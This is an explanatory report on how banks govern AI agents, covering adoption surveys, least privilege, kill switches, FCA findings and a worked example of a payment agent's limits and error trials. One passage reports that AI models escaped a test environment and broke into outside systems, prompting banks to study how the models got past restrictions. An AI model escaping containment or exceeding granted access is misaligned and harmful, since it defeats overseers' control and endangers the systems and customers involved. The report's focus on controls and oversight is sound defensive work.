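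By the same formula, if careless reviewers catch only 5% of bad payments instead of half, a £3 review of an ordinary payment is worth its cost only when the potential loss is at least £60,000. The firm would be paying for approvals that mostly add delay, and it should improve the review or restrict the agent's access before it hires more reviewers.

A business unit that pays for the reviews will be tempted to solve the problem by raising the threshold. It may have good evidence for doing so, such as several thousand small payments with very few errors. But the unit saves money at once, while the losses may come much later and fall on customers or another part of the bank. Risk management should therefore have to approve any increase, and the unit should show how many bad payments reviewers caught in amounts between the old threshold and the proposed one.

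## What banks did with their own agents in 2026

By 2026 many financial firms were using AI agents, but few let an agent commit money by itself. The broadest survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 52% of financial firms had adopted agentic AI. That figure is based on 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. It excludes another 276 respondents, who were AI vendors, central banks and other regulators. The full survey covered 151 jurisdictions.

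The survey counts a pilot as adoption. Of the firms, 29% were piloting agents and 23% had moved beyond pilots to the stages the survey calls "scaling" and "transforming". Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). More than half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on all AI, so for many of them, adopting agents probably meant subscribing to another company's product.

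Other surveys from 2026 give figures ranging from 13% to 80%. The highest comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA that Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. HK01 reports two Hong Kong surveys, one by the securities regulator (*代理型AI席捲金融業*) and one by a research centre at the city's Academy of Finance (*GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*). CIO Dive gives a figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit.

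| Survey | Financial firms that answered | Firms using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre | 352 worldwide | 52%, of which 29 points are pilots |
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 in the UK | 80% |
| Hong Kong securities regulator | 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed companies | 30%, and another 25% piloting |
| Hong Kong research centre | Number not given | 13%, and another 56% planning to |
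| Cloud Security Alliance | Number not given | 62% |

The figures differ partly because the surveys treat pilots differently. Without pilots, the Cambridge figure falls to 23%, fairly close to the Hong Kong regulator's 30%. The British figure covers only the 105 of 196 participating firms that completed the full questionnaire. None of these percentages measures how much authority the agents have.

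### Agents that advise and agents that execute

Most of the agents in the British survey support decisions that people make and carry out, which is the "recommend" level of a mandate. Only 2% of firms (about two of the 105) reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even including planned deployments. Firms were more willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers.

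The Cloud Security Alliance found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. The other survey's 2% may be so much lower because the two surveys measured different things. An agent that decides which files to read before it drafts a memo has some autonomy but not broad autonomy, so a firm could truthfully count it in the Alliance's survey and leave it out of the other.

Readers also can't reliably infer what an agent is allowed to do from the department that uses it. All the major US banks use agents in areas including payments and wealth management, according to a November 2026 news report carried by the Hindustan Times. An agent in a payments department might trace a failed transfer and draft the correction without being able to send it.

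Some agents can let money leave the bank without moving it themselves. If a fraud agent closes an alert and the bank then releases the suspicious payment, the agent has in effect approved it. A bank that lists this agent as "decision support" will set the agent's limits too loosely. The test should be whether the agent's output affects a customer or the bank's money before a person reviews it.

Large firms have set their clearest limit on AI in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

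*The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms as shifting from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected agents to clients' live accounts by that month. Firms were also testing agent-led payments in the FCA's AI Lab.

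### The framework JPMorganChase is building

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB on 22 July 2026, is the most detailed public account from a large bank. It sets out eight practices for governing agents, which the bank describes as part of a framework "we are building today" for more advanced future agents. The bank says many such practices are not yet used uniformly across the industry. Most of the advice is phrased as what "firms should consider", so the submission contains much more about which controls JPMorgan Chase thinks are worth having than about which ones already restrain its agents.

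The first practice is attribution, the ability to tell an agent's actions from those of a person or of ordinary software. Each agent may have its own identifier, and the records may show who started, configured, approved or supervised it. Attribution becomes harder when agents call other agents. If an employee asks one agent to update a customer's file and that agent passes the job to a second, an investigator cannot trace the update back to the employee from the second agent's identifier alone. JPMorganChase wants firms to keep "delegated-lineage records" so they can reconstruct who authorised an action, within what scope, and how the authority passed along the chain.

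Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its approved purpose requires. How a bank does this depends on whose identity the agent uses. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes between agents that have their own identity, agents that represent a person, and agents that act as privileged parts of a system.

A relationship manager who looks after 300 business clients might ask an agent to summarise one client's loans. If the agent acts on the manager's behalf and inherits the manager's permissions, it can open all 300 clients' files. Under least privilege, it can open only that client's file, and only until the summary is finished. An agent that has its own identity and serves every manager in the bank may have access to clients that the person asking is not allowed to see, so the bank has to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

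Runtime enforcement applies these limits when an agent acts, as the checkpoints in Singapore's SAFR framework do. JPMorganChase combines it with "zero trust", the principle that a system should not accept a request merely because of where it came from. The bank says a firm should not automatically trust sources such as the user, retrieved documents, tool output and other agents.

JPMorganChase's submission recommends that firms decide when an agent must escalate an action by considering the action's consequences, its sensitivity, its effect outside the firm and whether anyone can reverse it. A loan-servicing agent, for example, might correct a misspelt street name alone, need a person's approval to waive a late fee, and be unable to delete a payment history. The bank accepts that people cannot review everything when many agents work together, and recommends automatic controls alongside human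 approval.

It also covers how an agent behaves when something it depends on fails. If a credit bureau's system is down, an agent that keeps retrying could submit the same request hundreds of times. A better-designed agent would stop after a few attempts and hand the case to a person.

A bank can do only some of this when it buys an agent, so JPMorganChase wants policymakers to expect minimum controls and more openness from technology companies. Such a rule would save the bank money, but the British survey supports its complaint. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. For those systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts, and only 24% said they understood third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网.

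### How US banks tightened their controls

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Hindustan Times reported that no bank had yet suffered such an incident. It also reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had set up teams to study how the models got past their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses.

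The report's account of what the banks then did depends on unnamed banking and industry sources. It does not name the banks or give their number, and the number of sources varies from measure to measure.

| Measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limit what agents can access and separate them from critical systems | Four |
| Review kill switches and ways to find the processes an agent created | Four |
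| Test, reinforce or extend existing access controls | Three |
| Restrict agents' credentials and isolate test environments | Two |
| Limit how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limit how much work an agent can do | One |
| Test backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

A measure with only one source may be the practice of a single bank, and a bank described as "reviewing" its kill switch may not yet have a working one. Still, the measures are specific, and most match what JPMorganChase had proposed under its own name four months earlier.

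A limit on running time stops an agent after a set period, while a workload limit stops it after a set amount of work. Suppose an agent updates two loan files a minute and starts entering the wrong interest rate. It would damage 960 files in an eight-hour day, but a 30-minute limit would stop it after 60. If software restarts the agent automatically, the total goes back to 960, so a person or an independent program has to check a sample of the work before each restart. A workload limit of 60 files across all copies of the agent would cap the damage at 60 files, however fast they run.

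According to the report, banks are also keeping activity logs more firmly separate from the agents. A bank can test this separation by logging in with an agent's credentials and trying to delete a log record.

Passwords need the same protection, partly because an agent that finds an employee's password can act under that employee's name, and the log will then record the agent's actions as the employee's. Four sources said banks were studying how to detect this. A bank might look for activity from a server when the employee normally uses a laptop, or for activity while the employee is on leave.

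### What a kill switch and a fallback have to cover

Switching off an agent takes more than closing one program. If a lending agent has begun requesting credit reports on people who never applied for a loan, the bank would have to:

1. Cancel the agent's credentials, including temporary ones. Many systems issue access passes that last for a set period, so an agent could keep working for another hour if the bank only blocks new logins.
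2. Stop every copy of the agent and every process it started. The agent may have scheduled another batch of credit reports for midnight, and that job would run without it.
3. Hold any work that the agent has submitted but other systems have not completed.
4. Secure the logs, so that investigators can find out whose data the agent obtained.
5. Move waiting loan applications to the fallback.

Cancelling credentials comes first because a copy that is still running can do little harm without access. The bank must also decide in advance who may give the order, which Knight Capital left to its staff on the day.

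The fallback largely determines whether anyone will dare to use the switch. A bank's agent might handle 3,000 fraud alerts a day. If it were switched off and employees needed ten minutes for each alert, five of them could clear 240 in an eight-hour day, or 8%. Clearing them all would take more than 60 people. The bank could hold the payments behind the remaining alerts, which would delay many honest customers, or release them and accept more fraud. It could also use simpler software to pick the 240 most dangerous alerts for employees to review.

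A risk committee should make that choice before it approves the agent, because the manager on duty will otherwise hesitate to shut down a system that 3,000 customers are waiting on. A trial shutdown should include the slowest part of the process, which may be giving employees access to a system they have not used for months.

### What the FCA found about registers and ownership

British evidence on how firms manage agents comes from the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a review of good and poor practice published on 19 October. The review covers all kinds of AI, so only part of it concerns agents. It uses examples from supervision, meetings with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the review includes 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements.

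Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision when risks appeared. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving new uses, which left auditors with incomplete documents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes one firm where an independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses before deployment.

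The FCA encourages firms to keep a register of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) calls this an inventory. A register compiled from managers' answers will miss the agents that managers have forgotten or never knew about. A bank can find these by comparing the register with the list of credentials it has issued. If the register has 40 agents and the access system has 55 agent identities, 15 agents are working without an entry.

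The comparison also finds agents that appear in the register but have no credentials of their own. Such an agent may have been retired, or it may be using an employee's login. The second possibility deserves an immediate check because it causes the same problems as a login shared by several agents.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. An agent's register entry should therefore name both people, perhaps an operations manager who can pause the agent and a senior executive who is accountable for it. Because these names go out of date when people change jobs, a bank could suspend an agent's credentials whenever its day-to-day owner leaves and no successor has accepted the role.

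The FCA holds firms responsible for the AI they use, whoever built it, but the industry is less settled on accountability. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, only 18% of financial firms placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, while 35% preferred to decide case by case. If a firm waits until after an accident to decide who was responsible, no one has a clear duty to prevent it.

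The FCA also doubts that human review can fix weak governance. Firms can take false comfort from it, particularly when checking becomes a formality, and Lewis Silkin reports that the model's underlying problems may remain. Monitoring after deployment seems to be a common weakness. The Bank of England and FCA survey found that firms more often had data controls before deployment than ongoing checks afterwards, and in its review the FCA criticised firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

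The review reports what "some firms" did, so it cannot show how common these failings are. The FCA intends to update the review. On 24 November, the FCA also published a separate page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on what it expects of firms and technology providers that develop or deploy agents in finance. It says that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

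### The limits that banks have not published

None of these surveys, submissions and press reports names a bank that has published an agent's limits, such as the largest payment it may send or the total it may commit in a day. They also don't describe any decision by a named risk committee to approve, refuse or withdraw an agent's mandate. JPMorganChase's submission explains how to think about limits but mentions no particular agent or amount.

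The reported ban on AI deciding trades at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater comes closest. It amounts to a limit of zero, but its scope is unclear. Trading firms have long used algorithms to split a large order into smaller ones and choose their timing and size, as Citigroup did in 2022, and the ban may not cover those choices.

Banks have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since criminals would use them. They have less reason to withhold how well the limits work, because a bank could report how many actions its hard limits blocked in a year, how often approvers refused a request and how long its last shutdown test took without helping fraudsters. Without such figures from other banks, a risk committee has to work out its limits from its own bank's transactions, losses and staffing.

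## A worked example of a payment agent's limits and evidence

An imaginary British insurer wants an AI agent to pay its 400 approved suppliers. The agent would pay 60 invoices a day, averaging £800 each. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to 15,000 payments worth £12 million. The figures are invented, and another firm would have to substitute its own, but the payment standards used in the example are real.

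### The mandate

The closest existing equivalent to an agent's mandate is the variable recurring payment, in which a customer lets another company take varying amounts from their bank account. Under the British standard, Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the customer agrees to a fixed payee, a maximum for each payment and for each day, week or longer period, and an expiry date. The bank must reject any payment outside these terms. The insurer's mandate has the same structure.

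| Term | Limit or condition |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Pay an invoice once and in full, if it matches a purchase order and a delivery |
| Payees | The 400 approved suppliers; the agent cannot edit the list |
| Largest payment | £5,000 |
| Total to one bank account | £10,000 in any 30 days, and 150% of last year's total in any 12 months |
| Total for all copies of the agent | £60,000 a day |
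| Speed and hours | 40 payments an hour, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days |
| Approval triggers | Bank details changed in the last 30 days, no matching order or delivery, or an amount over any limit above |
| End date | 12 months after approval, or any change to the model, prompt or tools |
| Accountable executive | The finance director |

Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, advises its users to base such limits on an analysis of their normal business, according to a copy of its controls published by Securitm. The insurer's normal day comes to £48,000. If invoice sizes have a standard deviation of about £800, a £60,000 cap would delay some payments on about eight days a year. A £50,000 cap would delay some on about 90 days a year, and staff would soon ask to raise it.

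A daily cap resets at midnight even if nobody has checked the day's payments. Rules for small online purchases avoid this by resetting their cumulative limits only when the customer passes another identity check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment company skip the usual two-part check on purchases of up to €30, provided that purchases since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* sets the British limits at £25, £85 and five.

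The insurer can copy this by releasing each day's £60,000 only after an employee has checked the previous day's payments against the bank statement and signed them off. If the employee were away for three days, the agent could pay out only £60,000 unchecked, instead of the £180,000 that a daily cap alone would allow.

### How much the agent could lose

At £5,000 a payment and 40 payments an hour, an insurer that needs 30 minutes to detect a fault and stop the agent could lose up to

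£5,000 × 40 × 0.5 = £100,000

The daily cap is lower, so it takes effect first, after 12 payments of £5,000 or about 18 minutes. But if a fault affects invoices of ordinary size, the agent would send 20 payments in half an hour, worth only about £16,000 in total. Faster detection reduces the loss from that kind of fault, and the cap makes no difference unless the fault lasts almost two hours.

The 30 minutes has to run until the last payment stops. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* warns that payments already in progress may still go through after a customer withdraws consent. The insurer should also assume it will not get the money back. On the US bank transfer network governed by Nacha's rules, a sender can reverse a payment only for specific errors, and the receiving bank does not have to process the reversal (Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024)).

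A fault can also last beyond one day. If the employee who signs off Monday's payments misses the fault, the loss could reach £120,000 by Tuesday evening. *Why are Exposure Limits So Important?* (Bennett, 2025) says Nacha's rules require banks to set exposure limits for customers who send payments and to monitor activity over several settlement dates. The insurer's managers should likewise see a running total for the week.

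If the insurer later ran ten copies of the agent, each with its own £60,000 cap, it could lose £600,000 in a day, more than 12 normal days' payments. A shared cap would limit the total loss to £60,000. US brokers must apply their thresholds to all their trading combined for the same reason. Variable recurring payments lack this protection because a customer can give several consents to pay the same payee, and Open Banking tells banks to treat each one separately.

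The shared cap must also work when two copies act at once. If £3,000 of the cap remains and both copies check it in the same second, each could send a £3,000 payment, and together they would exceed the cap. The payment system therefore has to reserve the money for one copy before it responds to the other.

### Why each payee needs its own total

Suppose a forger wants £20,000 from the insurer. One invoice for that amount would go to a person because it exceeds £5,000. Five invoices for £4,000 each would avoid that check, and their total would be well under the daily cap. The limit of £10,000 in 30 days lets two through and stops the third, which reduces the loss to £8,000.

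The limit applies to any 30-day period because a calendar-month limit would let a forger take £10,000 on 31 January and another £10,000 on 1 February. It also applies to each bank account number, so a forger cannot get round it by registering one account under five suppliers' names.

A patient forger could send one £4,900 invoice a month and take £58,800 in a year without reaching the 30-day limit. The annual limit guards against this. A supplier that received £12,000 last year has a limit of £18,000, so the fourth forged invoice would go to a person even if the supplier sent no genuine ones. Open Banking's standard allows up to six limits for different periods in one consent, so combining limits this way is technically routine.

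The agent could also split a payment itself, perhaps by paying a £9,000 invoice in two halves to finish its queue. The requirement to pay each invoice once and in full prevents this. A refund should not restore the supplier's allowance, or an agent stuck in a loop of payments and refunds could continue all day without reaching a limit. Open Banking does not allow refunds to restore the allowance for variable recurring payments.

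### How many clean payments the committee needs

These limits control the damage from a rare failure. The risk committee also has to decide how much routine error it will accept. Here it tolerates £25,000 of wrong payments a year, about 31 payments of average size. The error rate must therefore stay below

£25,000 ÷ £12,000,000 ≈ 0.21%

To find out whether it does, the insurer runs a trial in which the agent proposes payments and a person reviews every one before it leaves. If each payment has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that n payments in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The committee wants to know which error rates would make such a clean run unlikely, so it sets this chance at 5%:

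(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Under the rule of three, after n payments with no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons claimed that their operations had no complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3%.

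To show an error rate below 0.21%, the agent needs about 1,440 payments without an error, which takes 24 working days. If reviewers find one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, and the agent needs about 2,280 payments, or 38 days. With two errors, it needs about 3,020. At three minutes a payment, 1,440 reviews take 72 hours of an employee's time, which costs about £2,600 at £36 an hour.

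An ordinary audit sample would be far too small. *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, gives the example of an auditor who finds no departures from a control in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. The agent handles 60 items in a day, and a 5% error rate would mean 750 wrong payments a year, worth £600,000. The auditor's 5% is easier to justify because it refers to departures from a control, and a payment that lacks the right signature may still be correct.

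The insurer has to fix its testing plan in advance. If it extends the trial to 2,280 payments whenever it finds one error in the first 1,440, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.21% gets a second try, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong is well within the committee's tolerance, but it has only about a 24% chance of making the 1,440 error-free payments needed to pass the original trial.

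### When the calculation stops holding

The calculation treats payments as independent, but invoices from one supplier tend to share a layout. If the agent misreads that layout, it will probably get them all wrong. Statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of invoices per supplier and ρ measures how alike the results for one supplier are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The trial's 1,440 payments average 3.6 for each of the 400 suppliers. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 626 independent payments, and a clean trial shows an error rate below 0.48%, more than twice the tolerance. The insurer would need a longer trial or more varied invoices.

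The calculation also assumes that wrong payments are of average size. Five wrong payments of £5,000 would use up the year's £25,000, and the insurer would need about 9,000 payments without an error to show that errors were that rare. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item for which the risk of sampling is unacceptable. The insurer's reviewers can do the same by checking every payment above £2,000, only about five a day.

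The count of clean payments restarts when the model changes. The four releases of Claude Opus that Han compared were about 62 days apart on average, or 44 working days. An insurer that adopted every release would therefore have its agent on trial more than half the time. It would do better to skip some releases, if the provider keeps the old ones available.

The calculation is even less reliable against an adversary. One random error does not make others more likely, but a forger whose invoice gets through will send more like it. The trial may not have included any forged invoices, in which case its clean record is no evidence that the agent can recognise one. If the agent cannot, the loss depends on the limit for each bank account. The PCAOB notes that fraud ordinarily requires a broader investigation than an error. If a forgery succeeds, the insurer should stop the agent and find out how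 the invoice got through, rather than count it as one error in 1,440.

### Testing the reviewers

A trial can also show no errors because the reviewers missed them. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of cases, so the insurer has to measure the reviewers' thoroughness separately.

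Internal audit can do this with a seeded-error test, planting incorrect proposals, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. The auditors add 20 false invoices to the reviewers' queue during the trial. Five have changed bank details, five repeat an earlier invoice under a new number, five charge for goods that never arrived and five overstate the price.

If reviewers catch 18 of the 20 false invoices, their measured catch rate is 90%, but the test is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 68% would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and reviewers with a true rate of 99% would have about the same chance of catching 18 or fewer. If they caught 90 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

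The insurer should calculate the interval with the exact binomial method. The common shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives a range from 77% to 103%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods cannot be used when a study finds no adverse events, the result the insurer hopes for in its trial.

The lower the catch rate, the more clean payments the insurer needs in the trial. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, it needs 1,440 ÷ 0.9 = 1,600. If they catch only 68%, it needs about 2,100.

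It also matters which two invoices the reviewers missed. If both had changed bank details, reviewers caught only three of the five invoices of the kind a forger is most likely to send. The insurer should then change how the screen displays new bank details and repeat the test with more of these invoices. The test may also overstate how well reviewers catch false invoices in normal work, because frequent errors keep reviewers alert, and 20 false invoices among 1,440 is nearly seven times the error rate the committee tolerates.

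### A one-page report for the committee

The agent passes its trial with 1,440 clean payments, and the committee provisionally lets it pay invoices alone. The approval is provisional because the seeded-error test suggests that 1,600 clean payments would have been better. Each morning, reviewers check a random 25 of the previous day's payments and every payment above £2,000. Risk management writes a quarterly report from the payment system's records, without using the agent's account of its work. The first report covers 62 working days.

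| Measure | Result | Limit or response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent made alone | 3,720, worth £2.98 million | None |
| Largest daily total | £59,700 | £60,000 |
| Days when the cap delayed payments | 2 | Review the cap after 5 |
| Payments stopped by other hard limits | 7, all over a payee's total | Explain each one |
| Random sample | 1,550 reviewed, 1 wrong (£640) | Narrow the mandate at 4 |
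| Payments above £2,000 | 310 reviewed, none wrong | Investigate any error |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 0.18% | 0.21% |
| False invoices caught in the latest test | 18 of 20; both misses had changed bank details | At least 17 |
| Time to stop the agent in a drill | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Changes to the model, prompt or tools | None | Reauthorise after any change |
| **Recommendation** | **Keep the mandate, do not widen it, and repeat the bank details test** | |

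The 0.18% figure combines results from the trial and the quarter, which is valid only because the system did not change. Reviewers found one error in 2,990 payments, so the upper bound on the error rate is 4.74 ÷ 2,990, or 0.16%. Dividing by the reviewers' 90% catch rate raises the bound to 0.18%. If reviewers actually catch only 68% of errors, the bound is 0.23%, which is over the limit. The evidence is therefore good enough to let the agent continue, but not to give it more authority.

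The committee can also compare the result directly with its £25,000. The sample covered about 42% of the quarter's payments and contained £640 of error. The insurer uses the PCAOB's method and divides £640 by that fraction, which gives an estimated £1,536 of error for the whole quarter, or about £6,100 a year. An estimate based on one wrong payment could easily be several times too low, so the report gives the committee the upper bound instead.

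### Changing the mandate

The EU's payment rules offer a model for withdrawing and restoring authority. A payment company can skip the two-part identity check on payments that its software rates as low-risk, as long as its fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. If its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the company must immediately stop using the exemption. It may resume once its fraud rate has been back within the limit for one quarter and it has given the regulator evidence of this.

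Setting the conditions beforehand is worth copying, but two quarters is too long to wait when an agent could make 7,500 payments in that time. The recovery test is also too easy for an agent to pass. The European Commission counts fraud across checked and unchecked payments together, so the rate may fall simply because the company has gone back to checking everything. The insurer should count every wrong payment its agent proposes, including those an approver catches.

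| Change | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Upper bound below 0.21% for two quarters in a row, even at the reviewers' lowest plausible catch rate, and evidence about the new type of payment | Risk committee, on risk management's recommendation |
| Narrow | Four wrong payments in a quarter's sample, or fewer than 17 of 20 false invoices caught | Chief risk officer, who informs the committee |
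| Suspend | The agent pays a forged invoice, makes a payment with no decision record or runs in an unapproved version | The payment system automatically, or the payments manager on duty |
| Reauthorise | A suspension, a system change or the end date | Risk committee, or the chief risk officer for minor changes |

The finance director benefits from the agent's savings, so he or she can ask for wider limits but cannot grant them. Narrowing the limits or suspending the agent requires fewer people than widening the limits, because a mistaken suspension makes the insurer pay some invoices late, while wrongly widening the limits could cost it £60,000 in a day.

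Narrowing the agent's authority means that every payment above £1,000 waits for approval, which would be about 17 a day. The trigger of four wrong payments in a quarter balances the risk of restricting a reliable agent against the risk of failing to restrict an unreliable one. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, well within tolerance, would reach the trigger in about 7% of quarters, while one with a rate of 0.5% would reach it in about 95%.

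Nacha uses 0.5% for a similar purpose, as a threshold for the share of a company's debits returned as unauthorised over 60 days or two calendar months (Nacha's *Unauthorized Return Rate* (2021)). Nacha's *ACH Network Risk and Enforcement Topics* records that, when Nacha planned to lower the threshold from 1%, 0.5% was still more than 16 times the network's 2013 average of 0.03%. The threshold therefore identifies the worst senders and does not show what performance is acceptable. At 0.5%, the insurer's agent would make £60,000 of wrong payments a year, more than double the committee's tolerance.

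Widening the agent's authority is hard to justify with statistics. If the finance director wants the agent to pay invoices of up to £10,000, the committee can't rely on its record, which contains no payments between £5,000 and £10,000. The insurer might receive three such invoices a day, averaging £7,000 each, or £5.25 million a year in total. To keep wrong payments among them below £10,000 a year, the agent would need an error rate below 0.19%. Showing that would take about 1,575 payments without an error, or just over two years. A person can approve three invoices in ten minutes a day, so the committee should refuse the request and let the agent prepare those payments for approval.

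The amount of new evidence needed for reauthorisation depends on the change. A new model requires a new trial of at least 1,440 payments and a decision by the committee. If someone only corrects a supplier's name in the prompt, the chief risk officer can restore the mandate once the agent has passed a saved set of test invoices. The person who made the change should not decide whether it was minor. Internal audit checks the calculations once a year, as independent auditors must for payment companies that use the EU exemption.

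If the committee has not decided by the end date, the payment system withdraws the agent's permission to send money. The agent can still prepare payments, and employees send them until the committee meets.
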